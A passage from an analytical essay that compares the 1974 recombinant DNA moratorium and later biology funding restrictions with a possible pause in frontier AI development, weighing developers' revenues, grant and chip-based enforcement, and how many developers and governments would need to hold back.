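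So at least one institution had a financial interest in gene splicing during the moratorium, and two of the signatories were helping it. Yet no account suggests that this made either of them restart a forbidden experiment. One reason may be that Stanford had less to lose by waiting, because the patent protected its claim to the method however long the experiments stopped. An AI developer's lead consists mostly of currently having a better model than its competitors, and a patent can't preserve that lead during a pause.

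Over its lifetime the Cohen–Boyer patent family earned Stanford and the University of California $255 million in licence fees. *Is Bayh-Dole Good for Developing Countries?*, an article on American university patents, gives this figure, and so does the licensing office's own summary, Stanford OTL's *OTL overview*. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in about $184 million a day:

$16.96 billion ÷ 92 days ≈ $184 million a day

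$255 million ÷ $184 million a day ≈ 1.4 days

One AI company therefore earned as much in a day and a half as the founding patent of biotechnology earned in its lifetime. Tripling the patent's income to adjust for inflation would raise that to only about four days.

The comparison somewhat unfairly favours the sceptic, because licence fees were small relative to the business they were charged on. The Cohen–Boyer patents reportedly contributed to 2,442 new products and $35 billion in sales, about 190 days of Anthropic's revenue. Another family of biology patents from the same period, on putting genes into cells, brought in more licence income than Cohen–Boyer. Columbia University earned $790 million from it, a little over four days of Anthropic's revenue.

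In 1974 nobody knew these totals, so people could act only on what they expected. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg was already saying that cloned animal genes might completely change how drug companies made insulin and antibiotics. Someone who believed him had reason to hurry. But the fees would go to universities, and Cohen told Stanford's lawyer that he would not gain personally from the patent. For a scientist deciding whether to keep a promise, the money was far off and would mostly go to someone else.

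### The race to make human insulin

That had changed by 1978. The race to make human insulin in bacteria is a good test of the premise because it involved some of the same people within a few years of the moratorium, and companies were now paying. The scientists worked under NIH's 1976 safety guidelines, but nobody had paused insulin research, so the race shows how they responded to expensive rules but not how they would have responded to a pause.

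Manufacturers then extracted insulin from the pancreases of slaughtered pigs and cattle. In the mid-1970s a rumour spread that insulin would soon run short because people were eating less meat while diabetes was becoming more common. The concern was unfounded, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*, but it gave genetic engineers a popular reason to put the human insulin gene into bacteria.

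Three groups led the field. Gilbert ran one at Harvard. William Rutter and Howard Goodman ran another at UCSF, where they combined their laboratories. The third was Genentech, which Boyer, also at UCSF, had founded in April 1976 with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson. Genentech hired two chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura.

The NIH guidelines assigned each experiment a level of physical containment, from P1, which was close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) describes as requiring the equivalent of a military biological warfare laboratory. Scientists could clone rat genes under intermediate precautions, but cloning natural human genes required P4, and very few P4 laboratories existed.

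There were two practical ways to obtain an insulin gene. A biologist could take messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein, and use an enzyme to turn it back into DNA. Or a chemist could assemble the gene from its chemical units without taking anything from an animal. The guidelines did not cover a synthetic gene because they addressed the danger of putting unknown pieces of animal or viral DNA into live bacteria, and a synthetic gene contained none.

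Each group chose between these methods based on what it wanted. Harvard and UCSF preferred natural genes, which would help them learn more about how cells control their genes. Genentech wanted insulin it could sell, and a copied sequence was enough for that. Stern argues that university laboratories had to balance commercial projects against training students and answering scientific questions, whereas a new company had one aim and would go bankrupt if it failed.

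#### The breach at UCSF

The UCSF group took the early lead in 1977 by putting the rat insulin gene into bacteria, but the work breached the guidelines. A new plasmid had to be approved and then certified before use, and Axel Ullrich, a young researcher in Goodman's laboratory, used pBR322 when it had only been approved. He may have misunderstood the difference.

Yi and Stern disagree about what the laboratory did when it discovered the violation. Stern writes that Rutter stopped the work when someone told him about it, although the group did not formally tell NIH. Yi, citing a January 1978 report to NIH's recombinant DNA office, says the experiments ran from 16 January to 3 March 1977. According to Yi, the scientists discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones long enough to establish that one contained insulin sequences, and eventually destroyed the clones.

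The group then reported success with a certified plasmid. Some people later doubted that the scientists had done the experiment as published, because they finished it only three weeks after NIH certified the plasmid. The journal *Science* exposed the original breach about six months after publishing the result.

Yi's version relies on a document closer to the events and gives exact dates, so it is probably more reliable about what happened after 4 February. In both versions, the UCSF scientists did not disclose the breach when they published. A microbiologist at the university told *Science* that capitalism had "tainted interpersonal relations" in the laboratory. But the breach came more than a year before Rutter and Goodman's laboratories made their funding agreement with the drug company Eli Lilly, and the laboratories were also racing Harvard for scientific credit, so money may have made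 the competition worse without being its main cause.

#### Genentech's way around the rules

Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory and had seen rule breaches derail other projects, so he chose synthesis. Riggs later said the dispute over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan". NIH had declined to fund Riggs and Itakura's first project, the synthesis of a smaller hormone called somatostatin, so Genentech paid for it. Bacteria carrying the synthetic gene made somatostatin in August 1977.

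Insulin was harder because it consists of two separate chains. The team built a gene for each, grew them in different bacteria, purified the chains and joined them. They succeeded on 24 August 1978. Genentech's own scientists had been cloning in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco, with minimal safety precautions, while their competitors looked for biological warfare laboratories to work in. Gilbert told Gil that the method was inefficient and would work only for small genes, but Eli Lilly still signed a contract with Genentech.

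The guidelines led Genentech, the most commercial of the three groups, to change its method rather than move to another country. The change did little harm because the synthetic gene lacked the unknown fragments that had worried the rule-makers. But Genentech chose this method partly because it was convenient, and a profit-seeking developer who finds a way around a rule won't necessarily choose a safer method.

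#### Harvard goes to Porton Down

Gilbert's group made bacteria produce rat insulin in mid-1978. Soon afterwards Biogen, a new biotechnology company whose scientific board Gilbert chaired, agreed to pay for work on the human version. The group wanted to use natural human genetic material, so it needed a P4 laboratory. Biogen used its connections to get the group a month at Porton Down, the British military's microbiology laboratory.

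Four Harvard scientists flew over that summer with what Gilbert called "a laboratory in a kit". In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he describes how they changed all their clothes and showered on the way in and out, and kept gas masks at hand in case an alarm required them to sterilise the whole laboratory. They planned to find the human gene by matching it with the rat gene, which has a very similar sequence, and thought they had succeeded.

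Back at Harvard, Gilbert's team discovered that they had isolated the rat gene again. Gilbert explains in DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert* that glass plates they had brought from home still carried traces of it from earlier experiments. By then the month was over and Genentech had won.

The group went to Britain to comply with the American guidelines, and worked there under stricter conditions than it had at home. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory, American P4 laboratories were almost impossible to get into, and Porton Down had one available. Chira's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, a report in the Harvard student newspaper at the time, said that the experiment could take place only in Britain because the regulations there were less stringent, which would make the trip an evasion. Gilbert's description of the laboratory and Stern's account of the rules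 both suggest otherwise.

Ullrich made the second trip abroad that summer. Eli Lilly sent him to one of its sites in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser. He also failed, partly because his materials became contaminated on the journey, and he soon left to join Genentech.

There was no pause, so neither trip was leakage from one, but both support part of the sceptic's premise. Once companies had a reason to want human insulin quickly, they paid to move experiments across the Atlantic within weeks, using connections and buildings that a university laboratory did not have. The trips also show that counting relocated experiments is a poor way to measure harm, because the public may be no worse off if work moves from a place where it is forbidden to one with better containment.

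### Embryos, clinics and permissive countries

Reproductive medicine is a more recent test, because patients pay for it directly. Several start-ups announced plans in 2025 to edit human embryos to prevent inherited disease. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that one of these companies, Preventive, had looked for places that would allow such work, including the United Arab Emirates. Its investors included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The company said it would first study whether editing could be made safe.

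Preventive's search for a permissive country is what we would expect if the premise were true, but nobody has reported that the company has edited an embryo abroad for a pregnancy.

Clinics have gone further with a related technique, in which doctors combine genetic material from two women and a man so that a mother does not pass on certain diseases. It is illegal in the United States. Emma McDonald Kennedy (2026), writing for the Center for Genetics and Society, summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely sell it to travelling patients. Some promote it for uses well beyond the diseases it was intended for, without evidence that it helps.

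This may be the clearest case of biology work moving to make money and avoid rules. If Americans travel for a treatment they would otherwise have had at home, that part of the business is leakage. The treatments those clinics sell to other patients are continuation, and the summary gives no way to separate the two. The technique is also easier to move than a high-containment virus experiment, because a fertility clinic already has most of the equipment and the patients travel to it.

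In both cases, however, the American restrictions have no announced end, which is a reason to move even when the profits are modest. Both therefore involve a lot of money and a long ban, whereas the 1974 moratorium was short and had little money at stake. Biology has no example of a short pause in a profitable field, which would separate the effect of the money from the effect of the ban's length.

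### Why a profitable company might still stop

Defenders of the biotechnology industry have said that companies followed the voluntary DNA rules more strictly than universities did. The rules were binding on federally funded laboratories, and critics at the time expected privately funded ones to ignore them. The insulin race gives the defenders some support. The documented breach happened in a university laboratory, and an observer in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech, which had the most to gain, kept to a method the rules allowed.

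One race is too little evidence for a general ranking, and companies can more easily keep their breaches quiet. The UCSF affair came out because rumours reached a reporter. But companies had reasons to be careful. A public scandal could ruin a firm with one product, and Cohen told a meeting in 1976 that Stanford intended to require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Scheffler argues that local rules in the Boston area gave companies a settled way to operate.

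This is better evidence about safety standards than about pauses. A company that meets a standard can sell its product, and the standard may reassure its customers. During a pause, the company gets neither benefit, so one that willingly builds a better laboratory might still fight an order to stop using it.

A more direct objection is that a pause in training need not stop sales. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling the models they have, so they would not lose the $184 million a day as soon as a pause began. They would risk losing future market share. In the condition, most of *V* lies in later years, and a short pause may endanger only a small part of it.

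The size of the loss depends on how quickly old models lose their customers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A six-month pause would cost the company a smaller share of its sales than that, because only some of these customers would leave. Many had probably upgraded from an older Claude model and would have stayed with it if nothing better had been on offer.

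Customers are more likely to leave if a competitor has a better model. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months. If Anthropic stopped for six months and the developers of those models kept their pace, it would end up about two months behind them. If everyone stopped, it would keep its lead and most of its customers. A pause could therefore cost Anthropic much more if it stopped alone.

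Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models become able to improve their successors. The prospectus is meant to attract investors, so it may exaggerate how much the company would lose by waiting. These statements are also roughly what the condition predicts from a developer that expects *p*₀ to collapse if it stops by itself.

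#### Liability and reputation

The penalty and the loss of standing, on the other side of the condition, may be larger for an AI company than they were for a biologist. Anthropic has warned investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) and that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). It also said that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results. A company with so much to lose might prefer to wait until it understands a dangerous model better.

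Companies list such risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and CBS News quotes a specialist in share offerings who says long lists are common. So the warnings are weak evidence of what the company's managers fear most.

Liability also has an upper limit. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a risk that could cause $5 trillion of damage. Its owners can lose at most $1 trillion, so they bear only a fifth of the worst damage while keeping all the profit if nothing goes wrong. Lawsuits are better at discouraging moderate harms, which a company can pay for, than the catastrophes that a pause is usually meant to prevent. And a court would hold a company liable for the harm whether or not it had ignored a voluntary pause.

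A government order can change the calculation much faster. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce placed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company switched them off for all customers to be sure of complying. It restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. Anthropic gave up sales at once because breaking the law would have cost more. The episode shows that a government can make a company with large revenues stop, although it concerned finished products, and officials would find it harder to notice a secret training run.

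Stopping can help or harm a company's reputation. Reuters also reports that Anthropic fears "significant reputational harm" from government measures against it, whatever their outcome. Customers who depend on a model may see an interruption as a sign of unreliability, and only some will see it as a sign of care. A biologist who kept to the moratorium in 1974 gained the respect of colleagues, whereas an AI company that stops could please its safety-minded staff but lose a large client.

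### Reaching agreement before the money arrives

The condition suggests why Berg might be right that scientists must settle the rules before corporate scientists dominate a field. While *V* is small, a modest threat to someone's standing is enough to make them comply. Once companies have customers, investors and contracts to honour, the same threat does little to deter them.

The order of events in biology complicates his advice. Cobb (2025) points out in *Money and murder* that Stanford applied for its patent three months before Asilomar, and that representatives of various companies attended the conference. Boyer had been thinking about producing hormones such as insulin since 1974. If agreement had to come before anyone thought of profit, Asilomar was already too late. But the biologists did agree before companies employed many of the leading scientists, and before investors had put much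 money at risk.

Scientists had accepted the agreement's rules when little money was at stake, and the rules continued to shape their behaviour for a time when there was a lot. In 1978 Gilbert had a company paying for his work, two strong competitors and a prize he badly wanted, but he still took his team to England instead of cloning a human gene in an ordinary laboratory. The UCSF breach suggests, though, that the rules were under strain. NIH began to relax the guidelines late that year, partly because of new findings about how animal genes work. Yi thinks that campaigns by people who wanted to commercialise gene cloning also contributed.

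AI developers reached their present size without such an agreement. By Berg's reasoning, an agreement will be harder to reach now, and a voluntary pause is less likely to begin.

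## Grants, private capital and chips as means of enforcement

AI developers now have investors and contracts to honour, so someone would probably have to compel them to slow down. The sceptic's third premise is that public agencies could compel biologists by withholding grants, while AI's private funding leaves governments with nothing comparable to withhold. This is mostly right about biology, but it overlooks that frontier AI developers also need chips, which come from far fewer companies than their funding does.

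### What makes a lever strong

Withholding an input works best as a means of enforcement when the work needs that input, substitutes are poor, the authority has only a few suppliers to control or persuade, and it can see who is using the input, so it knows whom to cut off.

A weakness in any one of these reduces the effect of the other three. As a rough guide,

share of the work stopped ≈ *n* × *c* × (1 − *r*) × *d*

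Here *n* is the share of the work that needs the input, *c* is the share of the supply that the authority controls, *r* is the share of users who find a replacement, and *d* is the share of use that the authority can see. If *n*, *c* and *d* are each 90% and 10% of users find a replacement, controlling the input stops about 66% of the work. If half of them find one, it stops about 36%.

These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out time. Replacements usually become easier to find the longer a restriction lasts. A laboratory that loses its grant in January may find a donor by the following winter, so a means of enforcement that works for seven months can fail over three years.

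### How NIH grants bound biologists

Academic biologists in the 1970s needed grants for salaries, equipment and materials, and NIH supplied most of the money. NIH also had some influence abroad because, as Fredrickson notes, it supported European laboratories, including that of François Jacob and Jacques Monod at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Grants also made the work easier to see, because applicants described their experiments in advance and published the results.

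The day after the Asilomar conference ended, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the scientists' provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH released its full guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, on 23 June 1976 and published them officially in July. On the day of the release, NIH (1976) said the guidelines would immediately govern its own laboratories and those of its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors. It also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment procedures, which would make some breaches easier to spot.

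The guidelines were a condition of funding, not a law. Scientists followed them out of professional obligation and fear of losing NIH money, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Johnson (1982) explained to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies later agreed to require their own researchers to follow them. The guidelines did not cover research without federal money, although most companies chose to comply. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 and 1978 to close this gap. The strictest would have stopped all recombinant DNA research until the risks had been assessed. Two bills got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A weaker bill in 1980 would have required only that people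 outside the guidelines tell the government about their genetic engineering work, and Congress did not act on that either.

In 1981 David Baltimore and another scientist proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. By then many scientists thought the early fears had been exaggerated, and NIH had already relaxed most of the rules. The following February, NIH's advisory committee still voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory at institutions receiving NIH money.

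An agency can use grants to enforce a pause in two ways. It can refuse to fund the dangerous experiments, which is mostly what the US government did in 2014, or it can make following its rules a condition of its support, as NIH did in 1976. The second method can be far more powerful. Suppose a university receives $300 million a year in federal grants and a donor offers it $1 million for a forbidden experiment. Withholding federal money from the experiment wouldn't stop it, because the donor is paying. But if the university would lose all its grants for doing the experiment, it would be risking $300 million a year to gain $1 million. Neither method works on a company that has no grants.

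### The moratorium that nobody enforced

The main objection to the sceptic's premise is that scientists reportedly followed the 1974 moratorium even though no funding rule required them to. If they would have followed it regardless of who funded their work, private funding may matter less in AI than the sceptic thinks.

A defender of the premise could answer that scientists feared for their grants before any rule existed. Berg's committee had asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and Johnson dates its creation to 7 October 1974, less than three months into the moratorium. A scientist who did a forbidden experiment that autumn would soon have needed money from the agency that was preparing the rules. According to Grace, both participants and critics also often mention that scientists wanted to avoid regulation by outsiders. This answer is plausible but hard to test, because if the threat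 deterred scientists, there would be no punishments on record.

The UCSF insulin laboratory broke the guidelines in 1977, after NIH had made them a condition of funding, so the fear of losing grants did not always keep scientists to the rules. In 1974, scientists seem to have kept to the pause for a few months without a formal threat. Grants probably matter more when a restriction lasts for years and goodwill fades.

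### Stem cells after 2001

American stem cell policy is an example of a government withholding public money for years while leaving private money alone. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and obtaining them usually destroys an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to existing *cell lines*, which are populations of cells that keep renewing themselves in the laboratory. Scientists could still create and study new lines with money from other sources. The policy was based on ethical objections rather than safety concerns, and it had no end date.

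In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) studied the policy's effect on American research. They could not just count papers before and after the policy, because the field was new and growing quickly. Instead, they used publication and citation records to compare the change in the affected group with the change in a similar group that the policy did not affect, a method called *difference in differences*. Suppose American output in the restricted field rises from 20 papers a year to 39, but the comparison group suggests it would otherwise have tripled to 60. The policy's estimated effect is then a 35% reduction, even though output almost doubled.

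The actual shortfall was 35 to 40%, according to a summary of the study by ITIF (2012), a think tank that supports public research spending. ITIF overstates the policy by calling it a ban on federal funding. The same policy allowed the first federal funding for this research, as an earlier version of the paper by Furman and colleagues notes. Scientists mostly lost funding they had hoped to get.

American output recovered after 2003, which Furman and colleagues attribute to researchers at elite American institutions and to those who worked with foreign partners. Scientists who used private money needed a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, and a rich university could more easily afford one. Fred Gage, a leading researcher at the Salk Institute, told the magazine, "I would say that I'm limiting my effort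 in this field."

*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the policy had increased funding worldwide by prompting state governments, companies and philanthropists to step in. This could be true even though American output fell short at first, since new funders take time to organise. But some of these funders might have paid for the research anyway, so their spending alone does not show what the policy caused.

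The shortfall measures how much American research was missing, not where it went, so it is not a leakage rate. Some of the remaining 60 to 65% of research used cell lines that the government still supported, and some used other money. The foreign collaborations look most like leakage, because a partner abroad could work with newer lines that an American could not study with federal money. Research also expanded in countries without the restriction, but it probably would have anyway.

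Withholding public money therefore had a large effect, but the effect seems to have faded within a few years as scientists found ways around it. Frontier AI developers already have private funding, so they would not have to look for new sponsors as biologists did after 2001.

### The 2025 order on dangerous biology

The US government has since tried to control more research through its grants. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". This is research that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. The 2014 pause had covered only influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

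The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write a permanent policy. The result, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to a new review body. It also counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research. Scientists have already held back from making mirror bacteria, and in the United States a funding ban now reinforces that restraint.

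Neither Trump's order nor the 2026 policy bans privately funded research. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work by American entities would require further legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that earlier policies did not cover research without federal funding at all. Trump's order called for a strategy to limit and track this research within 180 days, along with a proposal for any new law officials needed. The deadline fell in early November 2025, but the policy published in July 2026 still left the question to a working group.

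For now, an institution that receives federal life-science money must report any privately funded dangerous research to its main federal funder every year. The government encourages but does not require the institution to prevent such research. It also encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. This warning gives little incentive to a company that never expects to seek federal money.

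An institution that receives grants and breaks the rules can immediately lose its current funding, and can lose all federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may also treat a violation by one researcher as a violation by the whole institution. University administrators therefore have a strong reason to monitor what everyone at their institution is doing.

The rules on foreign research are stricter. The order bars the government from funding life-science research in "countries of concern" such as China. The government may fund risky work in other countries only after checking that the institution can provide adequate oversight. Grant recipients must also certify that they do not run, join or fund research abroad that breaks the order's rules. This makes it harder for an American university to move a forbidden project to a foreign partner.

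However, a foreign laboratory with its own money can continue, and a funder that has withdrawn can no longer set conditions. Because NIH was paying for the work in Wuhan, it could tell EcoHealth to stop and report if a hybrid virus grew too well. Scientists may also keep designing dangerous organisms on computers, since the 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign institution, person or country of concern. Their designs could shorten the laboratory work if someone later resumed it elsewhere.

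The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up their review procedures. The policy set deadlines for these steps ranging from mid-October 2026 to mid-January 2027.

### Why withholding money would do little in AI

A government that withheld AI research grants would mostly stop people who do not train frontier models. University researchers depend on grants, but investors and customers pay for the largest training runs. Withholding grants might even help the companies that train these models, because they could hire researchers who had lost their funding.

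Government contracts might be more useful. An agency that buys AI services could require its suppliers to join a slowdown, much as NIH required its grantees to follow the guidelines. Its influence would depend on how much of a company's revenue it provided and whether the company could do without that income.

Private capital is certainly necessary for frontier AI, but nobody controls enough of it. A cautious investor who leaves makes room for another, and investors abroad may not follow the same rules. Customers' payments can also replace investment. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $0.57 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so revenue already covered nearly all of its operating costs:

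16.96 ÷ (16.96 + 0.57) ≈ 97%

Without new investment, Anthropic would struggle to pay for all the compute it has promised to buy, so its growth would slow, but it could still train models. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell what an investment was paying for, because the same money can fund training runs, salaries or the chips that serve customers.

### Chips and data centres

The best reply to the sceptic is that frontier training needs equipment that few companies can make and that is hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train.

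Most of the scarce equipment in biology was there for safety. Fredrickson recalls that in the early years of molecular biology, scientists handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug in between. Genentech did its cloning in a leased warehouse. Biologists needed the rare high-containment laboratories to do certain experiments safely, but someone willing to ignore the rules could often do them without one, whereas an AI developer who ignores the rules still needs a data centre.

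Each stage of making AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia and several other firms design the chips, and a few factories, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan, make virtually all the most advanced ones. They print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory that only a few companies supply. A government that could control any of these stages could limit the supply of new chips, and inspectors would have only a few places to watch.

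Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and most AI chips are in the United States. Barnett treats the United States and China as the two main AI powers but gives no percentage for either. He warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

| Test | Research grants | Private capital | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work needs it | yes in academic biology, hardly at all in frontier AI | yes in frontier AI | yes for training, much less for running a finished model |
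| Few parties supply it | yes in 1970s biology | no | yes |
| Substitutes are poor | at first, but less so after a few years | no, since customers also pay | yes for now |
| Its use can be seen | mostly | partly | yes in large data centres, no in small clusters |

Controlling chips could therefore restrain AI developers more than controlling grants restrained biologists. But NIH was already using grants to enforce its rules in 1976, and no government yet uses chips to hold back its own frontier developers. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which may slow a rival, but American companies can buy as many as they can afford. To enforce a slowdown at home, the government would probably need new legal powers over American buyers.

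Chips could also make leakage worse. A company that stopped training could rent its idle chips to another developer within days, and if it cancelled an order, the manufacturer could sell the chips to the next customer. A slowdown that covered only American developers might therefore give foreign competitors more compute than they would otherwise have. To prevent this, the government would have to control what happened to the spare chips as well as stop the training runs.

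### A draft agreement for monitoring chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a way to do this across borders. The United States and China would lead an agreement, joined by other countries, to prevent anyone from building AI far more intelligent than people until it is safe to do so. They estimate that if the United States acted alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

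A draft agreement from November 2025 would limit the size of AI training runs, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. It would prohibit new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Runs below 10²² would need no permission. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would forbid new runs of that size. People could continue to use existing models.

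To enforce the limits, governments would move most AI chips into monitored data centres. Nobody would be allowed to keep a concentration of chips elsewhere with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, among other means, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would initially need physical access to the chips to check that nobody was using them for a forbidden run.

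An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve half of that in practice, so 16 of them could perform about 8 × 10¹⁵. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but need about four years to reach 10²⁴. The size limit would make forbidden runs very slow, but it would not stop someone from secretly carrying out a smaller run that needed approval.

Scher and colleagues think the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI abilities, the end of the American lead and the risk that inspections would expose sensitive information.

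### Ways around a limit on chips

Barnett helped write the draft agreement, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its technical weaknesses. But he wants governments to act soon, which may lead him to stress how quickly they could lose control.

Smugglers can move chips without leaving the sales records that investigators would use to trace them. The danger depends on the number of missing chips more than on their share of the total. If the world had 10 million advanced AI chips and governments found 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for a very large training run.

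Anyone holding those chips would still have to power and connect them. A single site would use so much electricity that it could be detected. The holders could instead divide the chips among smaller sites and use *distributed training*, in which distant groups of chips train one model together. Researchers at large companies and in smaller groups are making this more efficient and publishing their methods. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Each of these measures would require governments to monitor more people.

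Renting chips abroad is simpler than smuggling them. A company barred from training at home could buy time in a foreign data centre without moving any equipment. Renting lowers both the cost of moving and the setup time in the earlier calculation of when moving is worthwhile, so even a fairly short pause could leak. A pause that covered only domestic data centres would be especially easy to avoid this way.

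Under an international agreement, rented compute could be easier to control than privately owned chips. Barnett recommends that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from large data centres instead. Many people could then use the chips while inspectors watched only a few buildings. This works only if the countries hosting the data centres cooperate.

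More efficient training is a harder problem, because it reduces the number of chips a developer needs. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. Sixteen H100s running for a year could supply about 2.5 × 10²³, or one four-hundredth of that. If efficiency improved threefold each year, they could train an equally capable model in a year-long run after about five and a half years of progress. If it improved sixtyfold, they could do so after about a year and a half:

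log 400 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.5 years

log 400 ÷ log 60 ≈ 1.5 years

Researchers would probably make slower progress during a slowdown because they would have fewer chips for testing ideas. But Barnett considers such progress almost impossible to reverse. He thinks governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold back development for more than a few months. The draft agreement would impose such restrictions.

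This weakens the reply to the sceptic. An authority can find a large data centre, but a researcher can develop a better training method with much less equipment. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, but this would fail if they moved to countries that refused to cooperate. Chip controls could therefore enforce a short slowdown fairly well, but a long one would also depend on controlling what researchers do, as the biology pauses did.

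Domestic chip production would weaken export controls more slowly. A country that cannot buy advanced chips has a strong reason to make its own, just as American states and donors had a reason to pay for stem cell research when federal money was limited. Replacing the chip supply chain takes much longer than replacing grants, because new manufacturing processes have historically needed decades to mature. But China already makes AI chips, and its factories do not need to match the best foreign ones to be useful. As they improve, foreign governments will have less to withhold, and any limit on Chinese-made chips will depend on the Chinese government.

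## How many developers and governments must hold back

The sceptic's fourth premise is that biologists had an easier task than AI developers would. Few laboratories could do the paused experiments, and most were in the United States or friendly countries, whereas AI has strong developers in both the United States and China, which are rivals. A lasting AI slowdown would need the Chinese government's agreement, because only that government could enforce a limit on Chinese-made chips.

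The number of laboratories that count as capable depends on how long the pause lasts. Some could have started a paused experiment the next morning, and others could have learned to do it within a year. A pause of a few weeks can succeed if everyone who is ready now agrees to it, but a pause of several years must also hold back newcomers. Governments should be counted separately, because one law can bind every laboratory in a country, so a compulsory pause depends on far fewer promises than a voluntary one.

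### Laboratories, followers and governments

Nobody appears to have published these counts. The ranges below are rough estimates, and a specialist could reasonably halve or double most of them.

| Paused work | Able to do it at once | Able to do it within a year | Governments over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 10–30 laboratories | several hundred | 10–20 |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | 2–10 laboratories | 20–40 | 8–15 |
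| Frontier AI, late 2026 | 5–10 developers | 15–30 | 2 for the leaders, 5–10 with the followers |

Gene splicing in 1974 required a plasmid, a few enzymes and the equipment of an ordinary microbiology laboratory. Few groups had done it, but many could have learned. Roy Curtiss sent his memorandum about the moratorium to hundreds of molecular biologists, which gives some idea of how many groups could have learned.

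H5N1 work was much harder to start. The two groups that had made the virus spread between ferrets published their methods in mid-2012, during the pause, but a newcomer would still have needed live virus and a high-containment animal laboratory. The pause had 39 signatories from eight countries, who represented fewer than 39 laboratories because some worked together.

How many AI developers must hold back depends on how close to the best a developer must be to count. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are the obvious American candidates. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan analysis that places two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, near the best American ones. Developers such as the Institute of Foundation Models, backed by the United Arab Emirates, are further behind. David Bellamy, a scientist there, estimates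 that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

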